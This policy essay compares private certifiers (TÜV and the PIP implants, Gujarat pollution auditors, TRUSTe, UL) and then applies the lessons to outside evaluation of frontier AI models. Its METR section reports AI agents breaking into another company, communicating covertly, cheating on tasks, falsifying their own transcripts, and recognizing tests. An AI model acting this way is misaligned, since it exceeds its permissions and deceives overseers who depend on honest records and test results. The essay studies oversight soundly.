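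A developer can do without an external evaluator if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a model that has already gone through the code's risk assessment. It can also do without one if it looked for a qualified evaluator early enough, for example through a public call, and could not appoint one. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

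The exemption for failed searches is sensible while evaluators are scarce, since developers might otherwise have to hire incompetent ones. But the developer sets the terms of the job, and if it offers two weeks of limited access to a model that needs two months of testing, good evaluators may decline. The developer could then report that it found nobody. The AI Office would have to read the offer to judge whether the search was serious.

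The code also has less legal weight than a harmonized standard, because following it does not create a presumption that the developer has complied with the Act. The European Parliament and Council noted this when they removed the Commission's power to give the code general legal force. The AI Office can therefore weigh a favorable evaluation as evidence but remains free to disagree with it. In Europe, a public authority makes the main judgment about frontier models, and private assessors have a supporting role.

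### The implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

The best-known failure of a notified body involved breast implants. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, appointed the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system, the procedures meant to make every implant match the approved design. EU law required an outside body to approve this system before PIP could sell its implants. In 2010 it emerged that PIP had filled implants with low-grade industrial silicone instead of medical silicone (Bristows, *Case Analysis*, 2017).

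PIP deceived its auditors with paperwork that described an approved medical gel. TÜV announced its visits in advance, and employees hid the containers of industrial silicone and the records of its purchase before the auditors arrived. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports of ruptured implants increased. A French court later convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud.

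Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the discovery. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV could have discovered the fraud from PIP's delivery notes and invoices.

To illustrate her argument, suppose a factory sells 100,000 implants a year, each with 300 grams of gel, so it needs 30 metric tons of gel. If its invoices show only 5 tons of the approved kind, the rest must have come from somewhere else. An auditor would not discover this by reading the factory's written procedures, but would find it in an afternoon by comparing purchases with sales, unless the manufacturer had also forged the invoices.

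Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the law had required of TÜV. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), issued in February, held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine the devices or read the manufacturer's business records. Once they had evidence that a device might not comply, however, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfill their obligations.

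The weakness of this rule is that a certifier's duties grow only when it finds evidence, which it seldom does without looking. PIP's deception worked because PIP had prepared everything TÜV was obliged to check.

### Whether a certifier owes patients anything

The court also held that notified bodies are involved to protect the people who use the devices. That helped patients, because TÜV's contract was with PIP, not with them. But the court left it to national law to decide when a careless notified body must compensate them (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*). National courts could not treat such claims less favorably than similar domestic ones, or make them practically impossible to win.

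Those courts had already disagreed. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable to victims whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it, while German courts had so far rejected every claim, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. An appeal court reversed the Toulon ruling in 2015, but France's highest civil court set aside that reversal in 2018, and a Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021. In Germany, the federal court ruled against Schmitt in June 2017, but in 2020 it held in another woman's case that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients.

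A certifier could thus owe nothing in one country and large damages in another for the same audits. If 10,000 women had each won the €40,000 that Schmitt asked for, TÜV would have owed €400 million. The AI Act does not settle the question either, but it requires notified bodies to carry appropriate liability insurance unless their government accepts the liability, so an injured person who wins in a national court has some chance of collecting damages.

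Supporters of the FRONTIER Act's immunity for verifiers could cite PIP as a warning. But the manufacturer was bankrupt, and immunity would have shielded the certifier, one of the few parties left that could have paid the patients.

### Tighter rules after the harm

European authorities tightened their supervision of device certifiers only after the scandal. In 2013 the Commission adopted rules under which experts from the Commission and other member states help assess organizations that want to certify medical devices. This made it harder for one lenient government to admit a weak certifier. The Commission also recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers without warning at least once every three years.

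The EU's 2017 Medical Devices Regulation made much of this binding law. A notified body must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test product samples. It can no longer argue in its defence, as TÜV did, that unannounced visits were not required.

The AI Act's own procedure requires notified bodies to audit developers periodically and lets them run extra tests during those audits, but it doesn't require the audits to be unannounced. Makers of medical devices that contain AI will still get unannounced visits under device law, but makers of face recognition systems might not. Notified bodies may demand access to the trained model only when all other reasonable ways of checking it have proved insufficient.

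The PIP case shows that a certifier can miss deliberate fraud if it relies on documents and on visits the manufacturer can prepare for. It does not show that private certifiers are worse than public ones, since a government inspector who announced each visit would probably have missed the fraud too. An AI developer could deceive its assessor in much the same way, by submitting a cautious version of a model and selling a more permissive one.

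For a model already on the market, an assessor could check for this cheaply by opening an ordinary customer account, repeating some of its tests, and comparing the answers with those from the model the developer submitted. This would be like buying an implant from a clinic and analyzing the gel. It would not work for a model that the developer uses only internally, so the assessor would need the right to make unannounced visits to the company.

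## Auditors paid by the firms they check: Gujarat and TRUSTe

Under the California, Illinois and federal designs, an AI developer would choose its own assessor and normally pay for the work. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had the same arrangement with their pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* and found that auditors became much more honest once the factories could no longer choose or pay them.

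### The ordinary audits

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant with high pollution potential had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

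The court had tried to limit conflicts of interest. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate from the regulator every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could keep a client for only three years in a row. An auditor that filed inaccurate reports risked losing its certificate.

Yet nobody involved trusted the reports. Plants said they could buy one for as little as $200 to $300, and they paid about $480 on average. An honest set of measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly $800, so many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use against polluters and hardly reviewed them. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator ignored them.

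### Four changes at half the plants

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator and studied all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that needed an audit from a private firm. They assigned 233 plants at random to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
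2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, which covered an honest audit and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements, usually within two weeks and without warning the plant.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

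An auditor could earn the bonus whether the plant passed or failed, so it did not have the fault of a contingent fee.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured chimney emissions at a sample of plants under the old system, so that the researchers could check the auditors' reports. The auditors had reported 7 percent of plants above the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the colleges found 59 percent above it. Most of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, where an invented number would let a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean.

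| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: excess of passing readings in auditors' reports over the colleges' measurements | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The new system thus removed about 80 percent of the false passes, though some auditors evidently went on inventing numbers.

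In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a passing reading at a plant under the new system than at one under the old. Better auditors therefore cannot explain the result, because firms that gave false readings under the old terms of work gave mostly honest ones under the new terms.

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured the plants' pollution themselves. Plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' own research network, reports a 28 percent reduction. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.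 The average depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping their readings shrinks the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues had reason to think those readings were real.

The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions in pollution. These plants also faced the greatest risk of severe penalties. Closure warnings and power cuts made up under 10 percent of the regulator's responses when a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but over 70 percent when it polluted at more than ten times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed a plant's behavior only where it expected the regulator to act on them.

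By the researchers' tentative estimate, the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300.

### Which change did the work

The experiment compared the whole package with the old system, so it cannot show how much each part contributed. There were too few plants to test the parts separately.

Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to depend on one another. If a central fund pays the auditor but the plant still chooses, the plant can look for a lenient one. If the regulator assigns the auditor but nobody repeats the measurements, the auditor can make up the numbers without visiting the plant and still be paid. If colleges repeat the measurements but plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in business.

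The evidence on individual parts of the new system is weaker. Reported pollution under the new system fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system when the accuracy bonus began. The bonus probably caused the jump, but every auditor under the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else could have changed too. Audit firms also reported more accurately at old-system plants just after a college had rechecked one of their clients, which suggests that the prospect of a recheck matters in itself.

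Gujarat is therefore poor evidence for pooled payment alone, which Anthropic has endorsed for AI evaluators. If developers paid into a common fund but still picked their evaluators, an evaluator would have much the same reason to please them.

The blogger gulzar05 (2015) called the old system a "disingenuous" baseline. He argued that anyone could have predicted that auditors hired and paid by polluters would do badly, and that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works. The result may have been predictable, but the size of the problem is still worth knowing because most proposals for AI assessors start from the same baseline.

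Gujarat's regulator adopted part of the package in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and the regulator requires rechecks of their work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. The plants pay the auditors again, but at a fixed price. This resembles the European rule for a few AI systems, under which the company pays the notified body but the Commission chooses it. The experiment did not test having plants pay a fixed price themselves, but this arrangement should keep most of the benefit, since a plant that can neither pick its auditor nor negotiate the fee has few ways to influence the audit other than bribery.

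India's national audit rules of 2025 are weaker. They create an agency to certify auditors and forbid auditors from having other ties to the companies they audit. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that a company can still hire its own auditor and that the rules leave payment to later guidelines. The government wanted private auditors because 5,671 of the state pollution boards' 11,562 posts were vacant. American legislators give a similar reason for wanting private AI assessors. But a regulator without enough staff to inspect factories may not have enough to recheck the auditors either.

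### From chimneys to AI models

The Gujarat rechecks worked because two laboratories that sample the same chimney should get similar readings. If the auditor reports 140 milligrams per cubic meter and the college finds 300 a week later, the regulator has good reason to suspect the auditor, at least when such gaps occur repeatedly.

Some AI tests are nearly as easy to repeat. A second team could put the same 500 questions to the same model, compare the scores, and confirm from the logs that the first team had run the test. That would catch the crudest kind of cheating, making up results without running the test, which seems to have been common in Gujarat.

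It would not settle harder questions. Suppose one team spends 200 hours trying to get weapons advice from a model and fails, while another succeeds after 150. The first team may have been lenient, less skilled or unlucky, and no instrument can show which. Instruments also cannot determine how much remaining risk is acceptable. A bonus for accuracy would therefore suit tests with fixed questions and scored answers, but it might tempt evaluators to spend less time on open-ended attacks, which are often more informative.

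The number of rechecks also matters. Suppose a lenient evaluator wrongly passes 29 percent of what it examines, as in Gujarat's old system. Ten independent rechecks would have a 97 percent chance of exposing at least one false pass. But if the evaluator assessed five models a year and a supervisor rechecked a fifth of them, there would be only one recheck a year, with a 29 percent chance of exposing a false pass. The supervisor would do better to repeat a fifth of the tests within every assessment.

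Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of auditors. The Gujarat study had 42 audit firms in its first year, whereas Fathom thought only a handful of organizations could qualify as MROs. With three evaluators, a developer would get the same one about a third of the time and would have good reason to stay on friendly terms with all of them. The supervisor would also have to match evaluators' skills to the risks being tested, and only one group might be able to test for a particular biological danger. In that case, the supervisor would have to rely on fixed fees and rechecks instead.

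Duflo and colleagues thought that assignments should last longer than a year when an auditor needs time to learn a complicated client's business. Frontier developers are complicated clients. A long assignment gives the evaluator that time and, if the developer cannot end it early, removes the fear of losing next year's contract. But it also gives the two sides more time to become friends.

They note that an audit market with a few large firms may do better than one with many small ones, because a large firm has more reputation to lose, but that recent American history gives little support for relying on reputation without government oversight. They cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

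AI regulators would also need to act on honest reports. Judging by Gujarat, better assessments would mostly change the behavior of developers that expected serious consequences. Under California's law, an unfavorable assessment has no serious consequences, and the Illinois fines are small.

### A privacy seal on the wrong websites

Gujarat required its plants to have an audit. Voluntary certificates add another problem, since the worse companies may be the most eager to get them.

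Websites paid TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year to display a privacy seal meant to reassure visitors. Microsoft and eBay used the seal, and in 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsed private seals of this kind as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked whether the certified sites deserved their visitors' trust.

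Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites. The software entered a different email address in each site's sign-up form and counted the messages that came back. It also installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman combined these results with TRUSTe's membership list for roughly half a million of the most popular sites.

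| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

A site with the seal was therefore more than twice as likely to fail SiteAdvisor's tests as a site without it. Sites with the seal were still more likely to fail after Edelman allowed for popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail.

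TRUSTe had done little to remove bad members, revoking only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Some of its rules merely repeated existing obligations, such as the federal requirement to let people unsubscribe from commercial email.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, saying that 12 percent of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. It said that two of the four certified sites Edelman had singled out were no longer in the program and that a third was on the member list only because of a database error. It also argued that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes condemned sites unfairly.

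Errors in the list are unlikely to explain the result. If certified sites had failed at the same rate as the others, about 23 of the 924 would have failed, so 27 of the 50 failures would have to be mistakes. The objection to SiteAdvisor's standard is stronger, especially since Edelman sat on the company's advisory board. One certified site, which offered "free" gifts, sent 485 emails a week to a test address, and its privacy policy allowed it to pass addresses on. The site could have kept every promise in that policy, but its visitors probably took the seal to mean more than that.

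Edelman also examined BBBOnLine, a stricter seal connected with the Better Business Bureau. Applicants had to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of its 287 sites, about 1 percent, failed. With so few failures, the advantage over uncertified sites was not statistically significant in his fuller analysis. The program was slow, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed to new applicants.

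### How a low bar attracts the worse firms

Economists call this adverse selection. The people who most want a product are the customers its seller should least want, such as bad drivers buying car insurance. An invented example shows how this can happen with a seal.

Suppose a seal costs $8,000 a year and requires nothing beyond what the law already does. Most visitors already trust an honest, well-known shop, so the seal would add only $5,000 to its profit before the fee, and the shop does not apply. Another site sells its visitors' email addresses to spammers and looks slightly suspicious. The seal would reassure enough people to earn that site $20,000 before the fee, so it applies. If many sites are like these two, the seal ends up mostly on sites that sell addresses.

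Raising the price would make this worse. At $15,000, the suspicious site would still buy the seal, but even fewer honest ones would.

A stricter rule works better if it costs bad firms more than good ones. Suppose certified sites have to stop selling addresses, which earns the suspicious site $30,000 a year. The seal is no longer worth having for that site, while the honest shop gives up nothing. Once visitors learn that they can trust the seal, it might bring the honest shop more than $8,000, and then the shop would apply.

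The certifier has little immediate reason to make that change. Edelman pointed out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that certifiers earn a fee for each certificate and nothing for a refusal. TRUSTe had this problem even though it was a nonprofit at the time. Senator McNerney's office promised that MROs would be nonprofits too.

In theory, visitors should eventually notice that the seal is worthless, and sites should stop paying for it. Edelman suggested that many visitors learn slowly, so later members can live off a reputation that honest early members built. TRUSTe's history fits this explanation. None of its 28 members in January 1998 failed the later SiteAdvisor tests, compared with 3.4 percent of its 1,554 members in January 2006. (He had no old test results and assumed that a site's conduct stayed the same.)

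Edelman argues that a certificate is a good sign to buyers only if trustworthy firms are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. The TRUSTe seal failed this test, since about 0.17 percent of trustworthy sites had it, compared with 0.38 percent of untrustworthy ones.

The first version of SB 813 could have produced the same pattern, because full protection from negligence suits is worth most to the developer that expects the most suits. In the earlier example of a strict and a lax certifier, a careful developer expected $3 million a year in damages and a careless one expected $15 million. If a lax MRO had charged both $4 million for full protection, only the careless developer would have bought it. Even without that protection, a company with a poor reputation may want an assessment more than a trusted company does.

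The analogy is weaker for frontier developers because there are only a few of them. Large customers and journalists judge each one by name, so a bad developer cannot easily pass for a good one. The analogy is stronger for the many smaller companies that sell chatbots or hiring software, whose customers may know as little about them as visitors knew about the websites TRUSTe certified.

Compulsory assessment solves this problem. Every large developer in Illinois has to hire an auditor, so having one is not a sign that a developer is good or bad. Developers can still shop for a lenient certifier, however.

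### The reviews that TRUSTe skipped

In November 2014, the FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe. The agency alleged that TRUSTe had told the public it reviewed every certified company each year but had skipped the review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe had also become a for-profit company in 2008 but had not required its clients to stop describing it as a nonprofit.

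TRUSTe indicated that it had missed fewer than 10 percent of its reviews in those years, according to Winston & Strawn's *Seal program TRUSTe settles FTC charges*. Its chief executive expressed regret but called the problems isolated, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

TRUSTe paid $200,000, or less than $200 for each skipped review. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, also barred TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process. Because TRUSTe ran an approved children's privacy program, it had to report on that program in more detail and keep full records for ten years. Each future violation could cost up to $16,000, which was a more serious threat than the original payment.

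The case concerned a broken promise to conduct annual reviews and did not settle whether the certified companies deserved their seals. A certifier that had never promised annual reviews could have skipped them without making that false claim, and an AI verifier with a vague plan might be able to do the same. A supervisor could guard against this by setting a minimum number of reviews and requiring each verifier to report how many it had completed.

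Edelman wanted certifiers to be liable for negligence, and regulators to publish complaints about certified sites. TRUSTe earned money from visitors' trust but tried to avoid responsibility for it by telling users in its terms not to rely on its certifications. The FRONTIER Act would give AI verifiers similar protection by law.

### The laboratory that insurers needed

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests electrical equipment and other products, is the usual example of private certification that worked. William Henry Merrill, an engineer, inspected electrical installations at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago and founded UL the next year. Many of the installations could have started a fire or electrocuted someone, but the fair had no major electrical fire, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*.

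Fire insurers, also called underwriters, supported the laboratory's early work. Unlike Gujarat's auditors and TRUSTe, they had a financial reason to want strict tests. Suppose an insurer covers 20,000 houses, and a badly made lamp adds a 1 in 2,000 chance of a fire in each house every year. The insurer can expect ten extra fires a year. At $40,000 each, they would cost it $400,000, so it would be willing to help pay for a test that kept the lamp out of those houses. A laboratory that approved dangerous lamps to please their manufacturers would soon be useless to the insurer.

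Manufacturers now pay for the testing, so UL has the same conflict of interest as other certifiers. But people who could be hurt by a bad product, or have to pay for the damage, still ask for the UL mark. Stores may refuse to stock an uncertified appliance, and building inspectors look for approved equipment. Federal workplace rules require independent approval of some products, and the government recognizes several competing laboratories, including UL, to provide it. A manufacturer therefore wants a certificate that these buyers and officials will accept, which the most lenient laboratory may not provide.

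The evidence that UL made products safer is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. One fair without a major fire proves little, since nobody knows what would have happened without Merrill. UL has also encouraged people to write its history, and one of the books that UL (2019) lists is a memoir by a UL president. Other changes, including better materials and building codes, also made electrical products safer, and it would be hard to separate UL's contribution from theirs.

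For everyday AI products, insurers could play a similar role. If AI customer service agents often promise refunds that their owners don't owe, an insurer will see the claims within months. It can charge less for products tested by a reliable laboratory and stop accepting certificates from a laboratory whose certified products keep producing claims. But an insurer of frontier models might wait decades for a catastrophe to show which laboratory had been too lenient, and the first catastrophe could bankrupt the insurer.

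## What outside evaluators can establish now: METR's work on OpenAI's models

A certifier of frontier models has no past catastrophes to learn from, so it has to examine the models and their developers directly. Some of the most detailed public examples of this work come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models. In 2026 it investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) and tried to measure the ability of one of the models involved. A certifier would need the same kinds of evidence, though METR certified nothing in either case.

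### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. METR published a proposal for independent investigations of such incidents on July 28, and the next day it agreed with OpenAI to carry out a limited one. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on August 26.

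Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six days there in all. The two sides had agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and why, whether they worked together or hid their actions, and whether the test itself had contributed to their behavior.

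The agreement left out much of what a certifier would want to know, such as how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behavior arose in training, and whether the planned repairs would stop it. The Decoder reported that METR had acknowledged a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months. OpenAI also chose the dates, June 26 to July 13. By its own account, agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May, and they compromised OpenAI's systems after July 13.

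For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's actions and reasoning), selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. To check for missing transcripts, METR picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that it had transcripts from the agents that wrote well over 95 percent of the relevant messages, though many transcripts had small gaps.

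This check is useful to any assessor because a company can mislead an outsider by choosing which documents to hand over. It is limited here because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts. The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers at some length, but they could not search the company's systems themselves. They also could not run the unreleased research model used for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers' access to that model too.

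METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. They seemed to be seeking Hugging Face's data mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. They took part even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

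The agents had also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts. All of these were small experiments, but METR could not rule out others that were better hidden. Because the transcripts were its main evidence, that possibility adds some doubt to all its other findings.

### What METR could publish

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The material OpenAI removed included a description of how the research model was trained and used, which might help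 explain the model's behavior.

METR took no fee, but it still had a reason to be gentle. It wrote that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this concern affected its judgment in drafting and editing, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. A ban on contingent fees, like the one in California's law, would not solve this problem, because METR was worried about losing access rather than money.

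OpenAI had more control over METR's earlier evaluation of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, published on June 26. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it changed no conclusions at their request (METR, 2026). But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight".

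That warning would apply to a certifier working under the same contract, since the developer could keep unfavorable conclusions from its customers.

### Free credits and a suspect model

OpenAI gave METR free credits for its API, the service through which outside programs use its models, and METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth in six days. It needed them because there was so much text, with many transcripts running to millions of tokens (a token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of a word). If the transcripts averaged 2 million tokens, the whole set came to about 2 billion words, which would take one person about 65 years of full-time work to read.

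The investigators therefore had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although about 5 percent of the agents in the attack were Sol too. They named three dangers of this in the METR report. First, Sol made mistakes. One copy left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Second, Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent's action was plainly deceptive. Third, Sol might have lied. METR noticed no lies but was not confident it would have caught them.

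TNW reported that Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the team, called the work a "slop-vestigation". It also pointed out that the tool, the subject and the funder all came from the same company. The criticism is fair, but the three problems are not equally serious.

The free credits probably compromised METR less than a $400,000 fee would have, since METR spent them on the investigation. But they let OpenAI decide how fast the investigators could read. OpenAI first allowed them 40 million tokens a minute and, when they asked for more, raised the limit to 400 million by the third visit. A less cooperative developer could have kept the original limit, and few outsiders would have seen that as obstruction. A public fund could pay for the computing, but the developer would also have to guarantee enough of it.

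The choice of model is harder to fix. There is no obvious reason to expect a competitor's model to protect Sol, but OpenAI would have to send its secrets to the competitor. Running an open-weight model on OpenAI's computers would keep those secrets in-house. Even if that model were less capable, the investigators could have it read a random tenth of the transcripts and see whether it reported anything that Sol had left out.

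### Three scores for one model

METR's June evaluation shows how hard it would be to set a pass mark. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this does not measure how long the model can keep running.

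Sol often cheated on METR's software tasks, and METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score such attempts.

Suppose a model tries ten tasks that would each take a person 24 hours. It solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if cheating counts as success, and 40 percent if the tester excludes the tasks where the model cheated. The model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is therefore above 24 hours only if cheating counts as success.

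For Sol, the three methods gave horizons of 11.3 hours, more than 270 hours and 71 hours. Suppose a certifier must refuse any model with a horizon above 24 hours. It could compare the limit with the estimate alone or also consider the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the data.

| How the tester scores cheating | Estimate and interval | Refuse if the estimate is above 24 hours | Refuse unless the whole interval is below 24 hours | Refuse only if the whole interval is above 24 hours |
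|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| Left out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| As success | Over 270 hours (no interval given) | Refuse | Refuse | Unclear |

The same model passes or fails a 24-hour limit depending on whether the certifier counts cheating as failure and whether it considers the confidence interval. A statute would probably leave both choices to the certifier, so the limit would fall short of the objective criteria that the California Chamber of Commerce wanted in SB 813. A developer looking for an easy certifier could pick one that counted cheating as failure and ignored the interval, and that certifier could truthfully say it was following METR's standard method.

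Counting cheating as failure in a safety test also makes a model look less capable the more it cheats, so a developer whose model cheats often would find it easier to stay under the limit. The model might have been able to do the tasks without cheating. But counting cheating as success is no better, since cheating doesn't show that the model could. The tester could close the loopholes and run the tasks again, though the model might find new ones, and METR notes that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

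A cautious certifier would refuse to certify Sol under all three methods because nobody could measure it. The developer could fairly object that nobody had shown the model to be dangerous.

The lowest of the three estimates put Sol about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR called none of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research, relying on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. This is a sensible expert judgment, but it depends on information from the developer, and another expert could disagree without making an error that a court or supervisor could identify.

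### Models that recognize tests

METR observed that Sol often reasoned about its test environment, so its behavior there may be a poor guide to its behavior after release.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of ordinary tasks but never when it recognizes that it is being tested, and it recognizes nine tests out of ten. It will then misbehave in only 0.5 percent of tests and have a 37 percent chance of passing all of 200 tests. If it could not recognize tests, that chance would be less than 1 in 25,000.

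METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehavior was so obvious and that OpenAI had detected and reported it, because this suggested that the company would notice more serious misbehavior too. If a later model showed far fewer faults, which a certifier would normally welcome, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to hide them. METR wrote that ordinary testing before release cannot determine whether such a model behaves better or hides its faults, because that takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

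Researchers interviewed in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) doubted that current tests predict much, even for models that are not hiding anything. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to ensure that results hold outside the test settings. Anka Reuel of Stanford University said evaluations were becoming less accurate as AI systems grew more complex, especially when several act together.

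### Certificates for models that have changed

An assessor may also test one version of a model while the public gets another. In April 2026, experts at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took six hours to find a way around all the safeguards against hacking in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and said its own tests showed that the final version blocked every serious method its testers had confirmed. AISI could not properly test that version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A certificate based on AISI's work would therefore have described safeguards that OpenAI no longer used.

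Testing every update from the beginning would be slow and expensive. METR took a shortcut with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already judged that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous in the ways it was studying. It then concluded that the new model was only a small improvement, with no changes to its design, training incentives or capabilities that would alter the risk. It also measured the model's time horizon at 2 hours and 42 minutes, which was in line with the trend. The shortcut works as long as the developer describes its changes honestly and the evaluator knows which ones matter.

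METR attached a similar condition to its review of an Anthropic report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. It had read a version from March 3, 2026, and Anthropic had not yet updated the public one. METR (2026) promised to publish a new review if the updated text changed in ways that materially affected its opinions.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose making such conditions standard. They warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so each audit should list the assumptions it depends on and lapse when one of them fails. For example, a certificate might remain valid only while the developer keeps a particular filter switched on and doesn't let the model run programs on users' computers. This is more precise than a fixed one-year term. SB 813's 2025 requirement that certifiers define a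 major update could have led to something similar. But somebody would have to watch for changes, and the developer would usually know about them first.

An evaluator also needs access to the next version of a model. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic withheld its updated Claude Mythos 5.1 model from AISI before release, although the two had worked together before. AISI had no legal right to insist on access.

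### Four levels of assurance

Current evidence may be too weak to show that a frontier model is safe, but it can support narrower conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state how much confidence each audit deserves, on a four-level scale. They acknowledge that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

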